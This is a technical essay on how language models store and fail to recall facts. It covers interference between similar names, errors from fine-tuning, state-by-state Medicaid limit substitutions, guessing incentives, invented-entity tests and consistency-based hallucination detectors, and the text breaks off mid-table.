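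With 128 or more dimensions, the models learned every fact. With fewer, the 16 answers have to share directions, and the theory predicts two kinds of error. In a gating failure, the model picks the right subject but the wrong relation, for example giving the city where Korvander taught when asked for something else. In crowding, it gives an attribute of a subject with a similar embedding, or an answer whose embedding is close to the correct answer's. The researchers counted an error as crowding if it involved one of the ten nearest neighbours.

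They also trained a control group with embeddings frozen at random values, so that the later weights had to store the facts. This group matches the linear memory more closely.

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Errors: right subject, wrong relation | Errors: similar subject's attribute | Errors: answer close to the right one | Median rank of right answer in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
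| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% | 3.2% | 2.9% | 36 |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 13 |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3 |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 124 |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 7 |
| Random wrong answer | – | – | 0.37% | 0.24% | 0.24% | about 2,048 |

In the three models with learned embeddings, between 84% and 89% of errors fell into a predicted family. Less than 1% would if the errors were random, because of the 4,095 possible wrong answers to a question, 15 are the subject's other attributes (0.37%) and each type of crowding covers ten more (0.24%). The share fell at the extremes, to about half of errors with 16 dimensions, where the model had learned almost nothing, and to about three quarters with 64, where it was 99% accurate.

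Nearly all of the predicted errors were gating failures. Only about 3% of errors were answers from a similar subject, though that is more than ten times the chance rate. These results suggest that other facts about Korvander are more likely than the painter to cause an error, but the experiment's design favored that outcome. Each subject was a single arbitrary token with random attributes, so no two subjects had similar names or similar lives, and a subject like the painter had little chance to interfere. The design also made gating failures unusually easy because any answer could belong to any relation, whereas a real model can at least rule out "botany" as a birthplace.

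The rank of the right answer suggests that these models stored many of the facts they got wrong. A gating failure is weaker evidence, because a model that had learned 15 facts about a subject but not the sixteenth might well answer with one of the 15. When the model with 48 dimensions got a question wrong, the right answer had a median rank of 3 out of 4,096, whereas a fact with no trace in the weights should rank around 2,048. If the model had just been picking at random among the subject's 16 attributes, the right answer's median rank in the errors would have been about 9. Even the model with 24 dimensions, which got 94% of questions wrong, typically ranked the right answer 36th.

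The frozen models show how much the errors depend on the way a model stores its facts. At 55% accuracy, only 39% of errors were gating failures, compared with 84% in a learned model of similar accuracy. The wrong answers came from similar subjects at close to the chance rate. But the right answer had a median rank of 7, so a scattered set of wrong answers doesn't rule out interference.

### New names that resemble old ones

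Testing for crowding by similar names requires a different experiment that varies the names. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* describes such an experiment with Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's full training data is not public, so the researchers used real facts that it already recalled reliably and invented only the facts they added. They counted a fact as reliably known if the model answered correctly in all 20 runs with different sample questions in the prompt.

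The researchers first confirmed that learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. They fine-tuned the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not, all of them real, and tested it on other facts it knew. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy held steady.

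There are at least three possible explanations. The model may be running out of capacity, so that new facts replace old ones. It may be learning to answer whether or not it has stored the fact, because every training example rewards an answer. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar keys.

To separate these, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a country. Some had realistic names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers always worded the question the same way and varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the new facts in every condition. With a million blended names, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many facts were added.

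A general shortage of capacity can't explain this, because the model stored a million facts about places named by identifiers while keeping nearly everything it knew before. The answering habit doesn't explain it either, because both sets of names gave the model the same practice at answering unfamiliar questions. The two sets differed in where their keys lay. In the linear memory, writing "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Milan in proportion to the overlap between the two places' keys. Writing a fact about an identifier changes the memory just as much, but the identifier's key is further from Milan's. Overlapping names could still exhaust the capacity in one crowded region, which is hard to distinguish from interference and may amount to the same thing.

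The researchers then replaced one or two tokens in each blended name with pieces of random identifiers, which gave four degrees of resemblance. Each group contained 10,000 new facts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for the new names were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
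|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Blended, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Blended, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Blended | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The damage rose at each step, but changing the answers made little difference. When the researchers replaced the real countries with invented ones or random labels, a million blended names still caused a loss of 38 to 41 points, and a million identifiers caused a loss of about 4.

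This is strong evidence that similar names cause the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the model loses stored facts or only the ability to guess. The spelling of a place's name is a good clue to its country, so the model may have answered some of the test questions by guessing from the spelling. A million blended names with randomly assigned countries would train the model not to rely on spelling, while random identifiers would not. Some of the 39 points could therefore be lost guesses rather than lost facts. Choosing questions that the model always answers correctly doesn't rule this out, because the model could also guess those answers correctly every time.

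It is also unclear whether the forgotten facts are still in the weights. The linear memory would still contain them, because adding a new pair leaves the old one in the sum. The researchers accept that some of the damage may be to recall rather than storage. Removing the new facts and checking whether the old answers return would help answer this question.

Accuracy fell more on facts the model knew less well. On those it answered correctly under some prompts but not others, accuracy fell 21 points, from about 64% to 43%, compared with 13 points for reliably known facts on the same measure. This fits the idea that it takes less crosstalk to lose a fact with a thin margin. But accuracy on the faintest facts dropped from around 16% to below 5% when the researchers trained the model only on facts it already knew well. So a model can lose access to a faint fact without learning anything new that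 competes with it.

### A remedy that protects the likely answers

The researchers propose self-distillation as a remedy. They train the model for one pass on familiar facts, so that it learns the question format, and keep a frozen copy. They then train on everything, penalizing the model whenever its next-token probabilities drift from the copy's. This cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training, ending within 1.5 points of it.

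Penalising drift only in the copy's 76 most likely tokens worked almost as well as penalising it across the whole vocabulary, with a loss of about 3 points in a test with 10,000 blended names. Penalising drift in 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, the same as no remedy. A penalty on changes to the weights also made no difference to the loss, unless it was strong enough to stop the model learning the new facts. These results suggest that the remedy needs to protect the relative probabilities of the right answer and its plausible alternatives.

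Developers who don't need a model to learn new facts can use a simpler method and update only the attention weights. A model trained this way learned the question format but only about 1% of the unfamiliar facts, and its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%. In ordinary instruction tuning on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, accuracy on known facts fell by 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, but by only 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training.

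### Overlapping names or less attention to them?

Experiments with invented people suggest an alternative mechanism. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B each person's birth year, death year, university and major. They then fine-tuned it on questions in which all the facts of one type, such as majors, were about people it had never seen. Accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on other types of fact and on real-world questions. Even a small number of new facts greatly reduced accuracy if the fine-tuning questions of that type included no known facts.

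The researchers link this damage to attention. As a model learned new facts, it attended less to the person's name when producing an answer and relied more on the rest of the question. The damage spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with similar meaning. If little information from Korvander's name reaches the step that retrieves the fact, the model can fail to answer "Turku" without any interference from the painter.

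The experiment with place names suggests that this isn't the full explanation. The question was worded identically for Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, so shared wording can't account for the difference between 39 points and 4. In that study, updating only the MLP weights also reproduced the forgetting almost exactly, with a final accuracy of 78.2%, compared with 78.0% when all weights were updated. The forgetting therefore doesn't require changes to the attention weights. Attention may still have shifted, because it depends on the vectors that the MLPs produce, and training on realistic names might weaken attention to realistic names in particular. Measuring attention to the names in the Bergadena experiment would help distinguish the two explanations.

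Dang and colleagues also found that adding a small number of familiar facts late in training restored attention to the names and recovered much of the lost accuracy, even though the test facts were not among those added. Training on other people's majors can't rebuild a major that the weights no longer hold, so at least part of the damage was probably to recall rather than to the stored facts.

### What carries over to large models

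Fine-tuning has the same basic effect in somewhat larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, learning unfamiliar facts lowered scores on known ones by 11 to 12 points, and self-distillation reduced the drop to 2 or 3 points. The graded comparison of names comes only from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Some evidence suggests that larger models also arrange facts the way *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes. In five models with up to 14 billion parameters, the researchers could read attributes such as birthplace or occupation from an entity's internal vector with a simple linear map. On a benchmark of facts that three of the models already knew, the map ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The researchers have not yet checked whether larger models' errors fall into the same two families.

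These numbers should not be applied to models trained on real text. The threshold of about eight exposures comes from a tiny model with a short training run, and it shifted when the arithmetic changed. The 84% share of gating failures comes from a one-layer model trained on random facts. In real text, facts are correlated, some are thousands of times more frequent than others, and names span several tokens. These differences could easily change which kind of interference is most common.

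Even with a large model, researchers can be sure that it has never read about someone they have just made up, though they can't be sure that it has stored a given fact. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of four pretrained models on 3,000 invented subjects and 15 relations. The models gave false answers more often for relations that are close to linear, meaning that a single linear map takes most subjects' vectors to their answers. The correlation was about 0.68 after controlling for the length of the names and prompts, and it stayed positive after controlling for how realistic the names looked.

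So how readily a model answers depends partly on which relation the question asks about, even when there is nothing to recall. Researchers can also run the earlier test for learned guessing on a large model by asking where a dozen made-up women with Dutch-sounding names were born.

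## Where the wrong answer comes from

The content of an error is also evidence of its cause. If a model gives Amsterdam as Korvander's birthplace, the answer may be the painter's birthplace or a guess based on a Dutch name. This is hard to check because thousands of people come from Amsterdam. It is easier to check facts for which a complete table lists every entity's correct answer, because a researcher can look up whose answer the model gave.

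### Another state's number

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has such a table because its income limits differ by state. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, a set of 153 questions. The limits were the highest incomes for pregnancy coverage and for infants under one, and the standard for parents and caretakers, each as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Only the name of the state changed between questions. The correct values came from an official data book and matched an independent source in 101 of the 102 cells checked.

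Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered each question twice, in separate requests, with no tools and no reasoning beforehand. They gave the right pregnancy and infant limits in 48% to 68% of responses, but the right parent standard in only 21% to 28%.

Feng fixed the rules for sorting the answers before collecting the data. A wrong number counted as another state's limit only if nothing about the state in the question or the federal rules could explain it. The first step was therefore to check whether the number was the state's own limit in a different reporting convention (some sources add five percentage points of income that the programme ignores), its limit in an earlier year from 2018 to 2024, or a standard federal figure such as 138%. An item counted as a reproducible substitution only if both repeats gave the same number.

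GPT-5.6 Sol reproducibly gave another state's value for 25 of the 153 items, 40% of its reproducible errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10 items, 20% of its reproducible errors. For infants in New Mexico, GPT answered 405%, which is New York's limit. For pregnancy in Louisiana, it answered 259%, which is Maryland's limit without the extra five points.

The difference between the models is less certain than those counts suggest. GPT ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, and its two answers agreed on 93% of items. Claude ran at its default setting, and its answers agreed on 77%. When Feng counted every item where either answer was another state's value, the totals were 34 for GPT and 27 for Claude, a gap that chance could easily produce.

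### Old values and lucky matches

The counts also depend heavily on how much a researcher knows about the state in the question. Feng repeated the count under four rules.

| A wrong answer counts as another state's value if it matches one and... | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| No further check | 37 | 47 |
| It is not the asked state's value in the other convention or in three earlier editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
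| It is not the asked state's value in either convention or in any edition from 2018 to 2024 (main rule) | 10 | 25 |
| It is also not any other number in the asked state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

Oklahoma shows why the numbers fall. Claude gave its parent standard as 41%, which is both Iowa's current figure and Oklahoma's own figure from 2018. The simplest rule would count that as a substitution, but it could also be an out-of-date value. Many states set the parent standard in dollars, so the percentage changes every year, and out-of-date values made up 12 of Claude's reproducible errors on that question and 13 of GPT's. Such an error could still involve a different kind of interference. A model trained on several editions of the data book has seen several answers to almost the same question, and it may give an older one that was copied more widely. Or it may never have learned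 the 2025 figure.

Other matches happen by chance. The 51 jurisdictions share only 30 to 36 distinct values for each limit, all within a fairly narrow range. If a model picks a whole number at random from 140 to 300, and 32 of those 161 numbers are other states' limits, about one pick in five will match some state's limit. If a pick also counts as a match when it is exactly five points below a limit, up to two in five will match. In the toy models of the previous section, the corresponding figure was below 1%.

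Real guesses match another state's limit by chance even more often than random picks do. A model that has learned which limits are common, and guesses one of them, will match another state nearly every time without recalling anything about that state. Asking twice screens out numbers that the model picked arbitrarily, but it doesn't remove this problem, because a model at temperature 0 will usually repeat the same guess.

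The strictest rule can undercount substitutions, because a longer list of Oklahoma's numbers is more likely to include, by coincidence, a value that came from Iowa. The true counts could therefore be above 8 and 15, or below them if many of the remaining matches are guesses.

Feng also tested whether stored facts were spilling over. If they were, the limits a model has stored should appear as wrong answers for other states more often than the limits it hasn't stored. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) proposes that common facts suppress rarer ones, which would suggest the same pattern. Feng could use only the 35 source states whose limit no other state shares, and found no significant effect in either model (p = 0.41 and p = 0.66).

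That result is weak evidence because 35 cases are too few. Suppose a model knew 20 of the values and six of them leaked, while only two of the 15 unknown values did. Known values would then leak more than twice as often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. Feng accepts that the null result does not rule out the mechanism, and that a match with another state's value does not prove the model retrieved that state's fact.

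### Why models guess

Guessing has to be taken seriously as an alternative because both stages of training encourage it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often someone would be wrong if they used the model's probabilities to tell valid statements from false ones in an even mix. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false responses to a question, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text overall.

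If a birthday never appeared in training, the model has no basis for telling the true date from the false ones. Its misclassification rate is therefore about one half, and the first term of the bound, which is twice that rate, is about 1. The second term is tiny because there are only two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 false ones. If δ is also small, nearly every response will be wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" avoids these errors, but its δ is large because the text it learned from usually gives a date. Training to predict text reduces δ, which makes the model more likely to name a date.

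Later training could correct this, but the usual grading favours a guess over "I don't know". Suppose a model gives Amsterdam a 15% chance of being Korvander's birthplace. Guessing Amsterdam earns 0.15 points on average. With a one-point penalty for errors, the average becomes 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70, so the model should decline to answer. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their ratings learn to score confident answers higher.

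Ordinary grading can make a more cautious model look worse. Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA. They then had it answer each question twice and decline whenever it judged the two answers inconsistent. Wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Models from three other companies showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question to indicate whether the model should guess, the method improved the score at every penalty for wrong answers they tried, including no penalty.

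Part of a model's guess can come from the relation in the question, such as "capital of", regardless of the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* reports attention heads in Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, that attend to the relation and largely ignore the subject. For prompts about capital cities, these heads raised the scores of many cities by nearly the same amounts whichever country the prompt named. The subject's own contribution normally makes the right city score highest. If that contribution is missing or weak, the heads still raise some cities' scores more than others, and the model can produce a plausible capital without using any fact about the country. The paper also reports early signs that the effect is less clean in larger models.

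A name's associations can mislead a model just as strongly. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a prompt stating that a person called Li Wei lived in Russia. When asked about this, Mistral-7B based its answer on the name's cultural origin instead of the statement in the prompt.

### Filters for shortcuts

Saynova and colleagues built a set of filters to detect such guesses, as part of a method they call PrISM. They applied the method to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, using prompts about seven relations, such as place of birth and field of work.

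The name filter keeps the name but removes the fact from the prompt. For Korvander, the prompt would be "Liesbeth Korvander is a common name in the following city:". The filter flags the model's earlier answer if it is among the ten most likely continuations. The prompt filter replaces the name with a pronoun. If Amsterdam is also among the ten most likely continuations of "She was born in", the wording may be responsible for the answer. The third filter looks for overlapping words and catches GPT-2 XL's answer that an invented character called Olre Hellspirit was originally from Hell.

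A flag means that a shortcut was available, but the model may not have used it. The name filter would flag a famous painter from Amsterdam with a Dutch name even if the model had stored her birthplace. The researchers therefore also checked whether the model was confident, counting an answer as confident if it was among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the question. They then used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorised the fact, with 1,000 views in 2019 as the dividing line.

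They then ran causal tracing on each group. This method adds noise to the subject's name, which usually makes the model's original answer much less likely. It then restores the model's internal state at one position and layer at a time, and records how much of the lost probability returns. If restoring the state at a location brings back much of that probability, the location matters for the answer.

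| Group | How the researchers chose the examples | Where causal tracing located the answer in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Correct and confident answers about well-known subjects, with no flag | A clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the name |
| Heuristics | Confident answers about invented subjects, with one kind of flag | No decisive location, though the name mattered more than in ordinary text |
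| Guesswork | Answers of the right type about obscure subjects that appeared for only one phrasing | Late layers at the final token of the prompt |
| Ordinary text | Wikipedia sentences whose next word is not a fact | Late layers at the final token of the prompt |

The results for the Llama 2 models were broadly similar. Blocking attention to the subject's name in GPT-2 XL also produced a similar pattern. It cut the answer's probability by about 80% for exact recall and 40% for guesswork, but had little effect for heuristics.

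When the researchers mixed examples of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in equal parts, the average looked like exact recall, even though only a third of the examples were. Earlier studies that selected answers only for being correct may have averaged over a similar mixture. Of the 1,209 correct answers from the first section, the filters flagged 335 for the wording of the prompt, 155 for the name and 20 for both. Only about 478 had a well-known subject and no flag.

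The group averages are clearer than the individual cases. A small classifier trained on the tracing results put examples in the right group 72% to 78% of the time, where chance would be 25%. In GPT-2 XL, it misclassified 52 of 250 cases of exact recall as heuristics. Results also changed with the probability of the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that their filters miss some shortcuts.

A larger gap for diagnosing errors is that the method has no group for facts that the model stored but failed to recall, because the exact-recall group contains only correct answers. If the model has stored Turku but outputs Amsterdam, the filters can show that Amsterdam was an easy guess, but not why the model failed to recall Turku.

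### Names that belong to nobody

Invented entities give a more direct check on guessing. Suppose a researcher runs the test suggested at the end of the previous section with 40 made-up women, after checking that no real person has their names. If the model says Amsterdam for 28 of them, guessing is enough to explain its answer for Korvander. If it says Amsterdam for two and declines or names various other towns for the rest, the name alone is a poor explanation, and interference from the painter becomes more likely.

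Invented names need care because a model can answer with facts about a real person who has a similar name. When Saynova and colleagues asked GPT-2 XL about invented people, places and works, 1,771 confident predictions triggered none of the filters, and some of these look like facts about real namesakes. The model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, probably because of Arthur Schopenhauer, and "Roch Chagnon" with anthropology, the field of Napoleon Chagnon. An invented name that resembles the painter's would therefore mix up the two causes under test. Using two sets of names solves this. One set should sound Dutch without resembling Korvaan, and the other should resemble it closely. A guess from nationality would appear in both sets, while the painter's influence would appear mainly in the second.

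*PhantomBench* applies the same idea to more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. The researchers recombined parts of real names to make new ones, such as "levamisole dermatitis" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and discarded any that appeared in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. They tested six models on the full set and 15 more on parts of it, and counted every response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

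The six models wrongly accepted an invented item in 16.2% of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Averaged over all question types, Llama 3.1 8B failed to decline 7.3% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

The form of the question mattered even more for some models that reason before answering. With little reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B accepted only about 5% of invented entities when asked whether they existed, but gave a place for 80% of them when asked where they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, accepted 3% of invented terms but explained the meaning of 35%. So a model that can identify a name as unfamiliar may still answer a question that assumes the name is real. Asking a model whether it has heard of Korvander therefore can't replace asking it where invented women were born.

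As mentioned in the first section, models treat rare concepts much like invented ones. This finding comes from comparing invented items with real ones that appeared at most 15 times in the same collection of text. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, models' rates of declining on invented items had a correlation of 0.755 with their rates on rare items, but only 0.322 with their rates on common ones.

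This is indirect evidence that guessing explains many errors about obscure entities. The benchmark records only whether a model answers, so it can't show whether the model gives the same answer for a real name and an invented one. Its largest question-answering source also had the person names removed, so it provides little evidence about birthplaces. Some of the correlation probably reflects general caution, since a model that often declines to answer will do so for both rare and invented items.

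Readiness to answer has to be measured separately for each model. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of 200 invented bacterial species and allowed them to answer that they had none. Llama 3.2 3B rated its knowledge above "none" for 92% of the species, GPT-5 for 2.5% and GPT-5 nano for 0.5%. Some names combined a real genus with an invented species, such as "Mycobacterium ferrum", which is a good way to build controls that have a real relative.

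What a wrong answer about a real species means depends on how the model handles invented ones. If it answers nearly every question about invented species, the wrong answer could be a pure guess. If it nearly always declines those questions but, under the same instructions, gives a confident wrong answer about a real species, it has probably learned something about the real name. However, it may only be familiar with the name and not have learned the fact in question.

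### Testing for neighbours

Testing a model with invented names measures guessing, but showing that neighbours supply its wrong answers takes a further comparison. Almost any two states have something in common, so it is easy to fool oneself by looking for a link after the error is known. New Mexico and New York share a word, which could seem to explain GPT's error. Louisiana and Maryland share no word, but somebody determined to find a link could point out that both have a Catholic colonial history.

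The researcher should fix the measure of similarity before looking at any answers. It could be how much two names overlap in spelling, or how similar the model's internal vectors for them are. The measure should produce a ranked list of neighbours for every entity, and the researcher should decide in advance how far down that list a match still counts.

The next step is to set a baseline for popular answers, since a famous person's birthplace will often match a neighbour's simply because it's a common answer. GPT-4o got only 33.6% right on 1,041 SimpleQA questions whose answer was a person's name, and *NameBERT* (2026) reports that the national origins of its wrong names largely mirrored those of the correct ones. A model that guesses according to base rates would produce this pattern, but so would one that confuses each person with a random other person.

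It's better to measure the baseline on the model under test, by asking it about invented entities of the same kind. Real-world frequencies may be the wrong baseline because models have their own default answers. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) documents stock names for invented people that differ between model families. One Gemini model used "Aris Thorne" 93% of the time, which census data would not predict.

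A simple way to combine these steps is to shuffle the errors. Suppose a model gets 200 birthplaces wrong, and 50 of the wrong answers match the birthplace of one of the person's ten nearest neighbours. The researcher randomly reassigns the 200 wrong answers among the 200 people, removes any assignment that is correct, and counts the matches again. Repeating this many times shows how many matches to expect if each answer is as popular as before but has no connection with the person. If the shuffled count averages 35, then similarity accounts for only about 15 of the 50 matches, and popularity explains the rest.

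The researcher has to shuffle within groups of similar names. People with Dutch names tend to have neighbours with Dutch names, many of whom come from Amsterdam. A model that guesses Amsterdam from a Dutch name will therefore match many of those neighbours' birthplaces, and shuffling across all nationalities would make these guesses look like interference. If the answers still match the closer neighbours when the researcher shuffles only among Dutch names, nationality can't explain the excess. For Medicaid, the researcher would shuffle within one of the three limits, and perhaps within regions, since neighbouring states may have similar policies.

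Feng's study did not rank the states by similarity, so it can't show whether the 25 and 10 substitutions came from similar states. Those counts are also small for such a test. Testing more limits, or another subject on which every state has its own number, would help.

Even a clear excess would not show whether the model had stored the correct fact. In the earlier two-fact calculation, the answer was the painter's birthplace whether Korvander's own fact had a strength of 1 or 0. Likewise, GPT could answer New York's 405% for New Mexico either because New York's number outscored a stored limit for New Mexico or because GPT had never learned New Mexico's limit.

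## Consistency across samples, phrasings and models

A more direct way to find out whether a model stored the right answer is to ask again and see whether that answer ever appears. Researchers sample several answers to the same prompt, reword the question, or ask other models, and they call all of these consistency tests.

Repeated sampling changes only the random choice of tokens, not the question vector or the scores. In the worked example, a plain question about Korvander gave Turku a score of 1 and Amsterdam a score of 1.2. Suppose a real model's scores are ten times as large, 10 and 12. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which doubles every gap between scores before the model turns them into probabilities. Each sample then has a 98% chance of naming Amsterdam, and all 15 samples in a set will name it about three times in four. Sampling therefore usually misses the right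 answer, even though the weights store it and its score is only slightly lower.

Rewording the question changes its vector, so a different answer can score highest. In the same example, Turku led by 9.5 to 7.5 after the rewording, which gave it 98% of the draws. Another model has different weights, so testing it helps show whether an error is specific to one model.

### The same answer fifteen times

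Detectors based on repeated sampling came first. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. Simhi and colleagues describe it in *HACK* as grouping a model's samples by meaning and measuring how widely they spread over the groups. If every sample names Amsterdam, the entropy is zero. SelfCheckGPT, from the same year, compares an answer with further samples from the same model. Both methods assume that a model's answers vary more when it makes them up than when it knows the answer. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, which fits that assumption well.

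Many errors don't fit this pattern. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

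The researchers also measured how well semantic entropy separates errors from right answers in four models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The score can fall below 0.5 because right answers sometimes vary, while self-consistent errors by definition do not.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with reasoning switched on and off. In all four comparisons, agreement between samples was a worse guide to correctness with reasoning on. For an 8-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar types of question, agreement scored 0.805 with reasoning and 0.869 without, on the same scale.

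A strongly learned related fact, a popular guess or a false sentence in the training text can each make one wrong answer much more likely than the alternatives, so a self-consistent error could come from any of them. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but suggest that these errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

Researchers also commonly use repeated sampling to label what a model knows. For *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues gave about 47,000 questions from the TriviaQA and Natural Questions datasets to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt included three example questions, and each model gave its most likely answer plus five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They treated a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference and as unknown if none did. On TriviaQA, the models got all six right for 65% to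 67% of questions and none right for 29% to 32%. On Natural Questions, they got all six right for 31% to 35% and none right for 60% to 64%.

Only 3% to 5% of questions fell in between, so the five extra samples added little to the first answer. Six right answers show that the model's response is stable, but a model that guesses Sweden from Astrid Lindgren's name may well do so all six times. A model that gets six wrong answers with one wording might also answer correctly with another. An earlier paper by Simhi and colleagues used a looser rule, counting a fact as known if at least four of five samples were right.

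### Thirty wordings of one question

Rewording a question often changes whether a model gets it right, even when its average accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They always took the most likely answer, so random sampling didn't cause the differences. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was the same. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly and averaged 37.4% across all the versions, but its grade depended on the wording for 30% of the questions.

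Calderon and colleagues found that their 13 models were insensitive to rephrasing. They ran 104 statistical tests comparing success rates between pairs of phrasings, with and without reasoning. Individual answers could still change between phrasings, because a success rate can stay level when about as many answers become correct as become wrong.

Many of the changes that Faghih and colleagues counted were not cases of a model recovering a fact. They graded responses as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For Qwen3 1.7B on SimpleQA, the grade for the original question differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases 22% of the time. But the model answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and the most common grade across the paraphrases was "correct" for only 0.6%, so at least 20 of those 22 percentage points were switches between a wrong answer and no answer.

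Kim and colleagues based the labels in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* on rewording questions. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B up to 30 paraphrases of each question, drawn from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They combined every paraphrase with three instructions, each asking for a bare answer, and five decoding settings, from always choosing the most likely token to sampling at a temperature of 0.7, for up to 450 attempts per question. If a model got the original question wrong, the other attempts decided the label. An error is a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer on any attempt, and a confabulation if it commits to a wrong answer on every attempt. A third label, expressed uncertainty, applies if the model is never right but admits doubt or declines to answer at least once. The researchers don't count these cases as hallucinations, because an admission of doubt warns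 the reader.

Two checks support the procedure. The paraphrases do not seem to have hinted at the answer, since on average they made the right answer about as likely as the original question did. The labels also stayed mostly the same when decoding changed. Llama produced identical text across conditions only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

The labels stabilized at about ten paraphrases, when their agreement with the labels from all 30 reached about 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this convergence was inevitable, because the researchers drew the smaller sets from the same 30 paraphrases, so agreement had to reach 1 once all 30 were included. Ten paraphrases therefore give mostly the same labels as 30, but a hundred might still turn up more right answers.

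With ten variants, the errors divided as follows.

| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that ask only for an answer | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| The same three, plus one that invites "I don't know" | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

The extra instruction turned nearly all the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. This suggests that the models had been guessing on many of these questions because the other instructions didn't let them express doubt. It doesn't show that they usually declined to answer when they could, because a single admission of doubt is enough to change the label.

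Kim and colleagues describe the confabulation rate as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. Extra attempts can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. Some confabulations may therefore concern facts the model would get right if the question were worded differently.

However, the bound assumes that every right answer comes from stored knowledge. If the model guesses correctly by luck, its error is also classified as a semantic illusion instead of a confabulation, even though the weights never held the fact. The share of errors caused by missing facts could therefore be higher than 0.36.

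### How often a guesser would pass

Suppose a model has never stored a fact but has a 5% chance of guessing it on each try. In ten independent tries, it gives the right answer at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 0.40. In 30 tries, the probability is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 0.79.

| Chance of a right guess per try | At least one success in 10 tries | At least one success in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|
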